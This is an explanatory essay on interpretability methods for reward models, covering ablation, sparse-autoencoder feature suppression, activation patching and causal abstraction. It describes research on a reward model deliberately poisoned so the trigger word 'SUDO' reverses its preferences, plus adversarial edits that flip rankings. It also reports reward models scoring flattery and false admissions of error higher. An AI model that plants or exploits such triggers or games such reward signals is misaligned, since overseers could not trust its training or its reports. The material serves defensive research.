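Removing a component can have a real, large effect on only one task and still not reveal what the component does. Jonas and Kording tested this on a simulated computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), treating three video games as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped one game but not the other two.

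The experiment correctly identifies which transistors each game needs, but it can't identify what they do, because the only behaviours it tests are games. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as lesion studies usually would, that a transistor only Donkey Kong needs is a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, which add binary digits and aren't specific to any game. One game may depend on a certain addition when it starts, while the others happen not to.

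An earlier parody, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, makes a similar point. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred hammer-damaged computers, finds that all the ones that display no picture have a damaged video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for displaying a picture. She is right, but she has learned very little about how a video card works.

It is easy to make the same mistake with reward models. Suppose that removing a component lowers a model's accuracy on safety pairs but not on chat pairs. The component might recognise harm, but it might equally respond to apologies, short answers or the word "cannot", if these distinguish the chosen responses in the safety set but not in the chat set. People chose benchmark categories such as "safety" and "chat" for convenience, as they did the games, and a network's components need not match them.

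This comparison has limits. Engineers designed the chip's adders for every program to use, whereas training may produce some components that respond to a single attribute. Unlike a transistor, a sparse autoencoder feature also comes with examples of text that activate it, which help narrow down what the feature responds to in a way that a lesion alone does not.

### Removing features one at a time

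In 2024 two researchers combined ablation with edits to the text. They trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, finding about 32,000 features in each layer. To look for features that affected the reward, they used the 2,000 preference pairs in hh-rlhf with the largest reward differences. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too many runs, so they selected 300 using attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much each removal would change the reward. They then removed each of the 300.

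One feature was active on "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02 and had no effect on the rejected response, where the feature was inactive. Other features were active on repeated text, web addresses, thanks and admissions of error. The researchers tested these features on responses they wrote themselves. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, although the answer was no better. A false admission that the user was right also raised the reward.

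Editing the wording changed the score, but ablating particular features often removed only part of that effect. Removing four features linked to the thanks lowered the reward, though usually not to that of the plain answer. Responses containing invented web addresses scored below an irrelevant remark about Paris, and removing the five strongest features for web addresses did not close the gap. For repeated text, removing two features together closed more of the gap than removing one, but a difference remained in a wider test.

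The remaining gaps could have several causes. The autoencoder may have divided one attribute among many features, so that ablating five is not enough. It may have failed to capture some of the state, or later layers may have compensated for part of the ablation. The edited text may also have differed in another way that the model scores; the researchers noticed, for instance, that adding punctuation raised the reward. Only this last explanation would mean that the ablation had removed the attribute's whole effect. A partial result is therefore a lower bound on that effect only if the features respond to nothing else, which the researchers could not guarantee.

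### Suppressing features to restore a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a larger intervention, with a control that many ablation studies lack. The researchers took preference pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them so that the ranking reversed, even though a person's preference should not. They did this in three ways:

- They had GPT-4o paraphrase the words to which the reward was most sensitive.
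- They added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.
- They put the word "SUDO" in the prompt. This worked only on a reward model whose training data had been deliberately poisoned to make the word reverse its preferences.

A sparse autoencoder on layer 12 supplied 16,384 features. The researchers ranked them by how much their average activity rose in the altered pairs, and selected the top 200. While the model scored a response, they replaced its state with

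new state = reconstruction + Σ (η − 1) zⱼdⱼ

Here the reconstruction is the autoencoder's version of the original state, zⱼ is the activity of a selected feature, and dⱼ is the direction the feature adds to the state. Setting η to 0 would remove the features exactly. The researchers used negative values, some so close to 0 that the difference hardly matters and others large enough to reverse the features' effect.

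They tested only pairs whose ranking had reversed, so the model started with 0% accuracy on the altered pairs and 100% on the originals. Any disturbance strong enough to reorder some responses would therefore appear to correct some errors. As a control, the researchers also suppressed 200 random features. The table shows the percentage of hh-rlhf pairs that the poisoned model ranked correctly.

| Alteration | Altered pairs, random features | Altered pairs, selected features | Original pairs, random features | Original pairs, selected features |
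|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 34.8 | 35.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| Warning and endorsement | 27.0 | 50.4 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| "SUDO" | 14.1 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 |

Almost none of the 35% recovery on paraphrases depends on which features the researchers selected, since suppressing random features recovered nearly as much. Without that control, the recovery would have looked like a moderate success. For "SUDO", suppressing the selected features restored 95% of the preferences, while suppressing random ones restored 14% and did the same small amount of damage to the original pairs. This is strong evidence that the selected features carry most of the trigger's effect. For warnings and endorsements, random suppression produced about half as much recovery as suppressing the selected features.

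The control is especially important here because the intervention changes more than the selected features. It passes the autoencoder's reconstruction to the next layer, which discards whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Random suppression discards the same information.

The effects on other tasks were less reassuring for some models. Suppressing the paraphrase features in a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered its RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to 59.6. Accuracy on maths fell from 73.2 to 37.2, while safety rose slightly, from 92.0 to 93.1. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on the conversations in hh-rlhf, so it may reconstruct mathematical text badly. The fall in maths accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the features serve mathematics. The cause of the damage to the Skywork model remains uncertain because the researchers ran the random control only on the poisoned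 model, whose RewardBench 2 score barely changed under either kind of suppression.

The study's other method trained a small linear model on the features to add a correction to each reward. It corrected 92% of the warnings and endorsements, compared with 50% for the previous method, but left the reward model unchanged. It is therefore weaker evidence about the reward model's criteria, since a correction learned from outside can work without identifying anything the reward model uses.

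### What each result supports

If removing a component that is active on long responses leaves the reward differences unchanged, the rest of the network can produce those differences without the component's normal output, on the pairs tested and with the replacement used. To argue that the model doesn't use the component, the researcher needs to rule out a weak intervention and self-repair. To rule out a weak intervention, the researcher can apply the same procedure to a component with a known effect, which should change the reward, as the injections did in MT. To check for self-repair, the researcher can compare the direct contributions of all later components before and after the removal, which takes only two runs per response. If one of them has risen to offset the loss, the model was using the removed component.

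If the reward differences change, the model depended on the component having something like its normal output, but that dependence may have nothing to do with length. Suppose the longer response wins 63% of pairs before the removal and 55% afterwards. If removing random components of similar size lowers the share to 56%, there is only slight evidence of a special link to length. If the random removals leave the share at 63%, the evidence is much stronger, and it is stronger still if resampling gives the same result as zero ablation and preferences unrelated to length stay intact. A double dissociation would also require a second component whose removal changes those other preferences but leaves the preference for length intact. Even then, only separate edits to length and detail would show which of the two the component responds to.

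## What does patching show that ablation cannot?

Resampling replaces a component's output with its output on a randomly chosen response. In patching, the researcher instead chooses a response that differs from the original in a known way. The two responses can be a preference pair.

1. Run the reward model on the better response. Store the reward and every component's activity.
2. Do the same with the worse response.
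3. Run the model again on one of the two, but overwrite one component's activity with its stored activity from the other.
4. Compare the new reward with the original.
5. Repeat with the next component.

Nadaf needed about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to patch all 64 attention and MLP parts of the Skywork model.

### Noising and denoising

The copying can go either way. In noising, the researcher copies activity from the worse response into the run on the better one, to see whether the better response loses its score. Denoising copies from the better response into the run on the worse one, to see whether the worse response gains. Dividing by the original reward difference puts both results on one scale:

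noising effect = (r(better) − r(better, patched)) / (r(better) − r(worse))

denoising effect = (r(worse, patched) − r(worse)) / (r(better) − r(worse))

Suppose the better response has a reward of 3.0 and the worse one has a reward of 1.0. If noising a component lowers the better response's reward to 2.2, its effect is 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4. If denoising it raises the worse response's reward to 1.3, the effect is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. An effect of 1 means the patch accounts for the whole difference. When the original rewards are close, dividing by their difference exaggerates the effect. The same fall of 0.8 would give an effect of 8 if the rewards had differed by only 0.1.

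*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions of patching often disagree. If two components each have an activation of 1 on the better response and 0 on the worse one, the effects of patching one of them depend on how a later layer combines the two.

| The later layer | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| Requires both | 1 | 0 |
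| Requires either | 0 | 1 |
| Adds them | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noising tests whether a component's normal activity is necessary for the better response's score, while denoising tests whether that activity is enough to raise the worse response's score. Denoising alone would miss both components in the first row, and noising alone would miss both in the second.

A late component can be enough to restore a model's answer without computing that answer alone, because its activation already includes the results of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the right answer, while noising shows that the model needs both the head and the neuron. In a reward model, copying the whole final state at the last token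 always gives an effect of exactly 1, so the result doesn't show how the model computed its score.

General damage can also raise the reward, so a useful control is to copy the same component's activity from an unrelated response. Real denoising should raise the reward more than this control does.

Finding no effect is ambiguous too, because a component's effects can cancel out. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, suppose component A lowers the reward by 1 and switches on component B, which raises it by 1. Patching B changes the reward and patching A does not, although B depends on A. Path patching can separate A's direct effect from its effect through B by letting A's new activity reach only one chosen component, while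 everything else receives the original activity.

### What a component carries

A component's output usually contains several kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them together. If ablating a component stops a language model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the component may represent the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the sentence states a location. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest choosing a second input for patching that changes only one of these. Patching from an Italian translation finds components that represent the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that represent the landmark.

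Suppose a component in a reward model encodes both whether an answer is correct and whether it is in the language of the question. Zero ablation removes both signals. Copying in the component's activity from a wrong answer in the right language changes only the correctness signal, so a fall in the reward shows that the model uses what the component encodes about this wrong answer.

Patching partly overlaps with ablation. Noising is resampling ablation with a carefully chosen source, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two names as equivalent. Denoising has no counterpart in ablation, because it can show that a component's activity adds something to a response that lacked it.

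### Driving neurons in area MT

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with the visual area MT. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* how they damaged part of MT in monkeys trained to judge the direction of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. After the damage, the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction. But the researchers pointed out that MT might only supply a "tonic, nonspecific drive" to another area that works out the direction.

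They then recorded from 60 MT neurons while monkeys did the task. For 76% of the neurons, the weakest motion that the neuron's firing could reliably distinguish was within a factor of two of the weakest motion the monkey could judge. The neurons therefore carried enough information for the task, though the brain might not have used it.

The researchers used stimulation to test whether the monkeys' judgements depended on neurons in MT. Neighbouring neurons there prefer the same direction of motion, so the researchers could find a cluster, note its preferred direction, and excite it with a weak current on a random half of the trials. If the judgements depended on those neurons, the current should make the monkeys report the preferred direction more often. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those it shifted choices towards the preferred direction.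 In two of the experiments, it changed the monkey's choices as much as making a further 7.7% and 20.1% of the dots move in that direction. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, the current shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

A nonspecific drive would not produce opposite biases at neighbouring sites. The recordings had also predicted the direction of each bias, which makes the result much stronger than just showing that MT matters somehow. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reports that raising the current from 10 to 80 microamps removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task.

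In this experiment, stimulation had no significant effect at about half of the sites, and the current may have spread to neurons with other preferences. Newsome and colleagues had also matched the dots to the neurons they were stimulating, so they did not conclude that all perception of motion depends on MT. The effect can also depend on the task. In an experiment described by Cicmil and Krug, stimulating MT shifted coarse judgements of depth but not fine ones, although some of the neurons were sensitive enough for the fine task.

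An electric current also produces unnatural brain activity. A weak current may excite sparse, scattered neurons instead of a compact ball of them around the electrode, according to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, researchers disturbed about a cubic millimetre of monkeys' visual cortex and made pictures to match how this changed what the monkeys saw. An image classifier judged only 3 of 20 pictures to be natural.

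Patching avoids this crudeness, but patching experiments often lack another part of the MT design, a prediction made in advance. Newsome and colleagues knew what each cluster of neurons responded to before they stimulated it, so they could predict which way the monkey's choices would move. A researcher who patches every component in turn on a preference pair has usually made no such prediction.

### When positions don't line up

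In most preference pairs, the responses differ in length and wording. Nadaf's software copies activity position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. Patching the prompt's positions has no effect, because the prompt is the same in both runs and each token draws only on earlier ones. After the prompt, the 40th token of one response receives the activity of the 40th token of the other, even though one might be a comma and the other the final answer.

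The mismatch is worst at the last token, from which the model computes the reward. If the patched response is longer than the other one, the copied activations stop before its last token. A patch to the final layer then can't change the reward, because no later layer can carry the change to the last token. If the patched response is shorter, its last token receives activations from partway through the other response. The measured effect of a late component therefore depends on which response is longer, which complicates Nadaf's comparison of attribution with patching on the Skywork and ArmoRM models.

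Patching only the last token of each response avoids the mismatch, since that token has the same role in both runs. But it misses whatever the component does at earlier positions.

Researchers can instead use minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens. Mueller's example for a language model is "The manager" and "The managers", which require different verb forms. For a reward model, the two responses could be "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". These match in tone and format, and if both names take the same number of tokens, they also match in length and every position lines up.

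Suppose denoising a component on this pair raises the reward of the wrong answer. The component may carry information about correctness, or it may just respond to the word "Canberra". A second prompt that asks which Australian city is largest can separate these explanations, because "Sydney" is now right and "Canberra" is wrong. The component's activity should favour Sydney if it carries information about correctness, but still favour Canberra if it only responds to the name.

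Patching can find only components whose activity differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between sentences about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two, but not components that represent both as political leaders. They recommend using inputs that differ only slightly when searching for components, and a wide range of inputs when confirming what those components do.

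Length is hard to test with patching because responses of different lengths don't line up token by token. Patching can test it only at selected positions, such as the last token, and only after someone rewrites a response to change its length and as little else as possible.

### States that no response would produce

Even with a perfect minimal pair, patching combines activity from two runs, and no single response might produce that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example with two neurons whose joint activity on ordinary inputs always lies within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching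 single neurons will eventually produce such off-distribution states if the region of ordinary activity has almost any shape except a box aligned with the neurons. They also found off-distribution states in practice with three common intervention methods, including sparse autoencoders.

Off-distribution states are sometimes harmless. If a change lies in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero, it does not affect that layer's output. For example, changing a reward model's final state at right angles to the reward direction leaves the reward the same, apart from the effect of normalisation. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that cancels out before the reward can still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

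The harmful kind activates a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which three hidden units read a state of four numbers, and a positive total means class A. The first two units respond to the two ordinary kinds of class-A state, and the third is never active on an ordinary input. They use a variant of patching that adds the average difference between the classes to a class-B state. For one kind of class-B state, the total rises from 0 to 0.5 and the network answers "A", as intended. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, so patching changed the answer through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

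Grant and colleagues also show that a patch can give the expected answer in one context and an unexpected one in another. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far the patched states are from ordinary ones.

Nadaf's software tries to do this for reward models. It measures how far a patched state is from the average state, relative to how much ordinary states vary in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. It calls a flagged patch harmful if the patch changes the reward by at least 10% of the original difference, and harmless otherwise.

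Both thresholds are doubtful. If a state consists of 4,096 numbers that are roughly normally distributed, ordinary states lie about 64 (the square root of 4,096) from the average on this measure, so a cut-off of 2 would flag nearly all of them. A sound patch to an important component would also have a large effect on the reward, so a large effect doesn't show that the result is spurious.

### The subspace illusion

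Networks often spread an attribute across many neurons, so researchers also patch directions. They replace one state's component along a direction with another state's and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search learns the direction by adjusting it until patching along it changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching along a single direction can succeed because that direction combines one that later layers ignore with a dormant one, which doesn't vary on ordinary inputs.

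- The first records length, but the reward direction gives it a weight of 0.
- The second is always 0, and has a weight of 2.
- The third records quality, and has a weight of 1.

Two responses of equal quality, one long and one short, have states (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Both have a reward of 1, so length makes no difference. The states differ only in the first neuron, by 2. Patching the direction that points equally along the first two neurons, from the long response into the short one, adds 1 to each of those neurons. The short response's state becomes (2, 1, 1), and its reward rises from 1 to 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

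The patch only transfers information about length from a neuron that has no effect into one that is normally inactive, which makes it falsely appear that the model rewards length. Patching either neuron alone would have exposed the error, since neither patch changes the reward. Grant and colleagues point out that moving activations along a dormant direction takes them off-distribution by definition.

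Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitively correct explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues reported in real language models to how the directions were trained and evaluated. They didn't dispute that the arithmetic can occur, but their reply means that finding an ignored part and a dormant part in a direction isn't enough to dismiss it. For a reward model, it would help to check how much activity along the supposedly dormant part varies over a large set of ordinary responses, because a small natural variation with a large weight could be a real part of the computation.

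### Several explanations for one network

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network follows a given procedure. The researcher writes the procedure as a short program with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. In an interchange test, the researcher runs the program on one input but sets one variable to the value it takes on a second input. The researcher then runs the network on the first input and patches in the assigned part's activations from the second. The test passes if the two outputs match, and the program's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests that pass.

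Two different programs can both pass every test. Suppose a reward model's final state has one neuron for length and one for detail, and the reward is their sum. One program computes length and detail and adds them. The other computes a single overall score and returns it as the reward. It also computes length minus detail, which has no effect on the reward. Now suppose response X has state (3, 1), response Y has state (1, 2), and we copy each variable from X into Y.

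| Variable copied from X | Reward the program predicts | Patched state of Y | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 + 2 = 5 | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Detail | 1 + 1 = 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Overall score | 4 | (1.5, 2.5) | 4 |
| Length minus detail | 3 | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |

The first two rows support a model with two criteria, and the last two support a model with a single overall score. Here, it is fair to call these two descriptions of the same addition, but a researcher can't use the test to choose between them.

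In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list all the candidate explanations. They often found that several algorithms matched the same network, and that a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

Sutter and colleagues went further in the same year, proving that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the map between them can be nonlinear and as complex as necessary. They also matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A map that powerful can do the computation itself, much as a large probe can memorise the labels it is supposed to read.

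Most researchers therefore use linear maps, which rule out the most trivial matches but not the pair of programs in the table. Testing a map on kinds of input it was not trained on is a further safeguard. Grant and colleagues did this with small artificial networks, training each map on one group of classes and testing it on another. Maps whose patched states strayed further from ordinary ones during training did worse on the new classes, and the amount of straying accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Maps trained only to bring each patched state close to ordinary states with the same values of the program's variables did better on the new classes than maps trained in the usual way to produce the predicted output. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, Grant and colleagues kept the usual training and added a related penalty for straying. At low strengths, the penalty brought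 patched states closer to ordinary ones without lowering interchange accuracy. But they warn that smaller deviations can still activate hidden routes.

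## Why do attribution and patching disagree about the same reward model?

Direct attribution and patching both score every component of a reward model, in units of reward, on the same preference pair. The components that contribute most directly don't necessarily have the largest patching effects. Nadaf compared the two methods on two reward models and found that their rankings of the components were almost unrelated, and sometimes partly reversed. Some disagreement is unavoidable, even in a model small enough to work out by hand.

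### A reward model with four units

Let c be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it is not. The model computes four units in order and then the reward:

u0 = 1

u1 = c × u0

u2 = length of the response

u3 = max(0, c × u0 − u1)

reward = 2 × u1 + 2 × u3

Unit u1 is active when the response is correct. Unit u3 is a backup that becomes active only if u1 is lower than it should be. Both require the constant u0. The reward does not depend on u2.

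A correct response has u1 = 1 and u3 = 0, so its reward is 2, and an incorrect one has a reward of 0. In the table, attribution, ablation to zero and noising apply to the correct response, and denoising applies to the incorrect one.

| Unit | Direct attribution | Fall when ablated | Fall when ablated with u3 | Fall when noised | Rise when denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
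| u1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| u2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Attribution credits u1 with the whole reward. But if a researcher sets u1 to 0, u3 becomes max(0, 1 − 0) = 1 and supplies the missing 2, so the reward doesn't change. Noising has the same result because u1 is 0 on the incorrect response. Denoising copies u1 = 1 into the run on the incorrect response, where u3 stays at 0, and the reward rises from 0 to 2.

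The reward has no direct term for u0, so u0's attribution is 0. Ablating u0 lowers the reward by 2 because u1 and u3 both depend on it. Patching u0 has no effect in either direction because its value is 1 on both responses.

Noising each of the four units in turn would show no effect, although the rewards of the two responses differ by 2. Denoising each in turn would produce exactly the same ranking as attribution. Whether attribution and patching agree can therefore depend on the direction of the patch.

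### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from causal inference for this distinction. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when all later components can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. Direct attribution measures the direct effect, while ablation and patching measure the total effect.

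*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. Ablating u1 has a direct effect of −2 on the reward and an indirect effect of +2 through u3, so the total effect is 0. Ablating u0 has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −2, so the total effect is −2.

The difference between the two measures also gives an estimate of self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the output by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. If ablation instead lowers the output by more than the direct effect, later components must be working worse without the head, which the paper calls "downstream breakage".

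A patching effect can be smaller than the direct contribution because of erasure as well as backup. In erasure, which McGrath and colleagues describe, a later component cancels what an earlier one added. Suppose one component adds 3 to the reward and a later one always subtracts whatever the first added. Attribution gives them 3 and −3. Removing the first doesn't change the reward, because the second then has nothing to subtract. No other component has taken over the first one's role, since it had no net effect to begin with.

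McGrath and colleagues found both mechanisms in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect of this replacement to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because it might also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. Later components compensated most for changes to the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers, which have few components after them.

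### Nadaf's two reward models

Skywork and ArmoRM both have 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters. For each model, Nadaf measured the fraction of the layers at which the running total of the reward difference first reached half its final value. He used 200 preference pairs from RewardBench for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

| Kind of pair | Skywork, depth | Skywork, mean size of final difference | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, mean size of final difference |
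|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The depths varied much more between pairs in ArmoRM (standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34) than in Skywork (0.06 to 0.13). Nadaf suggests that Skywork has a single mechanism near the output, and that ArmoRM's variation comes from its 19 outputs and the gate that weights them. The ArmoRM depths are approximate because he measured them using the plain average of the 19 output directions, whereas the real reward weights them differently for each prompt.

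Attribution pointed to the same late layers. ArmoRM's last MLP, like Skywork's, was among the ten largest contributors on nearly every pair.

He then noised each model's 64 attention and MLP components one at a time on the first pair for each of helpfulness, correctness and safety. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of each component's attribution and the size of its noising effect. A value of 1 would mean that both measures rank the components in the same order, and −1 that they rank them in reverse order.

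| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the description published with the software, Nadaf writes that the correlation was never positive. That is true of the two means, but not of the ArmoRM results for correctness and safety.

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, as Nadaf acknowledges. Three of the six are statistically significant, and all three are negative, but the test treats the 64 components as a sample and can't show whether another pair would give a similar result. The result also depends on the choice of statistic. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation between the sizes is 0.42, while the rank correlation is 0.125. Nadaf attributes the gap to the ordinary correlation's sensitivity to single extreme components. Rank correlation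 has the opposite weakness, because it gives the order of the many components that do almost nothing as much weight as the order of the few that matter.

The largest values for Skywork on the helpfulness pair make the pattern clearer. Nadaf numbers the layers from 0 to 31.

| Rank | By attribution | By noising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 1: 11.53 |
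| 3 | MLP 29: 0.91 | Attention 0: 6.09 |

On the correctness pair, middle layers had the largest noising effects instead. The attention parts of layers 11, 9 and 14 had effects of 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03.

### Does redundancy explain the late layers?

Nadaf's explanation is that the residual stream is redundant. If a patch changes a late MLP, parallel paths compensate, whereas nothing later can make up for damage to an early layer. He adds that a reward model's single output may allow more of this compensation than a language model's many outputs do, though he did not run the same comparison on a language model.

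Redundancy cannot explain the largest discrepancy among the late layers. In the Skywork model, only the final normalisation and the reward layer come after MLP 31, so changing its output cannot change the output of any other MLP or attention layer. Its total effect must therefore equal its direct effect, apart from the effect of normalisation. If MLP 31 adds 5.60 more to the reward for the better response than for the worse one, copying its last-token output from the worse response into the better one should lower the reward by a comparable amount. Yet Nadaf reports patching effects near zero for the late MLPs.

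A likelier cause is that his software stops copying at the end of the shorter text. If the better response is the longer one, patching MLP 31 has exactly zero effect, however much that layer contributes. Patches to earlier layers can reach the last token only through the attention layers that follow, so the earlier the patch, the more routes it has. This would raise early layers in the patching ranking and lower late ones, which would produce a negative correlation with attribution even in a model with no redundancy.

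Nadaf does not report which response in the helpfulness pair was longer, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The 5.60 may instead be MLP 31's contribution to the better response alone. In that case, MLP 31 might contribute nearly as much to the worse response, and a small patching effect would be correct. McGrath and colleagues avoided the length problem by intervening only at the last token, and in their experiment attribution and ablation agreed best in the late layers.

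Other researchers who patch language models take more care over length. The documentation for *transformer lens.patching* in TransformerLens, an interpretability library, advises using two prompts with the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs of unequal length. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps such pairs and uses section markers in the prompts to match their corresponding parts. That could work for responses with a fixed structure, such as a list of numbered steps, but not for most preference pairs.

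Which layers show the largest effect can also depend on which tokens the researcher patches. *What's in a Name?* (2026) patched language models that were answering questions about drugs, using only prompts of matching length. In one model, Meditron3, the effect peaked at layer 4 when patching the last token of the drug's name and at layer 25 when patching the last token of the prompt. The information starts at the name and reaches the end of the prompt in later layers. Nadaf patches every shared position at once, which combines these two patterns and may leave out the last token.

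### Why do the early layers have such large effects?

In the early layers, attribution and patching differ in the other direction. MLP 0 had a noising effect of 30.31, but its direct contribution was not among the top three, so it was at most 0.91. Self-repair can't explain this gap, because it makes a patching effect smaller than the direct contribution.

Part of the gap is expected, because early layers can affect the reward indirectly, through later layers. For this reason, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, consider direct attribution less informative about early layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that the first layers of a language model combine neighbouring tokens into representations of words in context. If reward models do the same, every later layer depends on those representations, and the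 first layers would, like u0 in the toy model, matter a great deal without directly affecting the reward.

But the size of the effect suggests that much of it is disruption. The average difference in reward between the two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4. Nadaf doesn't report the difference for the pair he patched. If it was close to average, noising MLP 0 had an effect of 30.31, about 4.7 times the whole difference, and left the better response scoring about 24 points below the worse one. A sound patch can have an effect larger than the whole difference if other components favour the worse response, but they would have to favour it very strongly to produce an effect this large.

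The patch itself would explain the disruption. Copying the whole state after layer 0, at every position, would make the model score the other response. Copying only the output of MLP 0 combines the initial encoding of one token with an MLP output computed for another, so later layers receive an off-distribution state at nearly every position of the response.

Disruption may also have inflated the effects on the correctness pair. The largest effect, 15.75, is 3.5 times the average difference for correctness. It came from a middle layer, so if disruption is responsible, the disruption isn't confined to the first layers.

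The explanations make different predictions, and Nadaf's software could test most of them with little extra work.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A backup takes over | After the patch, the contribution of some later component rises, and patching both lowers the reward much more |
| A later component erases the contribution | After the patch, that component's negative contribution shrinks towards zero |
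| The patch misses the last token | The last layer has an effect of exactly zero whenever the better response is longer |
| The patch disrupts later layers | Copying from an equally good response lowers the reward by about as much |

Denoising could also test whether this kind of redundancy explains Nadaf's result. If it does, denoising should agree with attribution better than noising did. This is what happens in the toy model, because the backup is inactive on the incorrect response. The test would have to patch only the last token or use responses of equal length.

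The most direct check is to patch only a component's direct effect, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* describes. The researcher runs the model normally on one response until just before the final normalisation, then subtracts the component's output from the state and adds its output from the run on the other response. The result should match the attribution of the reward difference almost exactly for every component. If it does, any remaining gap between attribution and ordinary patching comes from later components; otherwise, there is an error in the measurement.

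One possible reason is that the attribution leaves out the gains, the learned weights by which the final normalisation multiplies each entry of the state before the model applies the reward direction. Suppose the reward direction is (1, 1) and the gains are 3 and 0.1. A component that adds (1, 0) then contributes 3 to the reward, and one that adds (0, 2) contributes 0.2. Without the gains, they would appear to contribute 1 and 2. McGrath and colleagues include the gains in their formula. Nadaf's appendix gives a formula without them, but also states that the contributions add up to the model's own reward to floating-point precision, which would require including the normalisation. It is unclear which version produced the rankings.

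### When attribution and patching do agree

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared real patching with attribution patching, which estimates a component's total effect by multiplying the change that a patch would make to the component by the gradient of the output. The gradient passes through all later layers, so the estimate includes indirect effects. In GR00T N1.7, a model that controls robots, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.972 with the results of real patching. They were less reliable in π0.5, another robot model. For changes to the direction named in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but real patching gave a negative effect.

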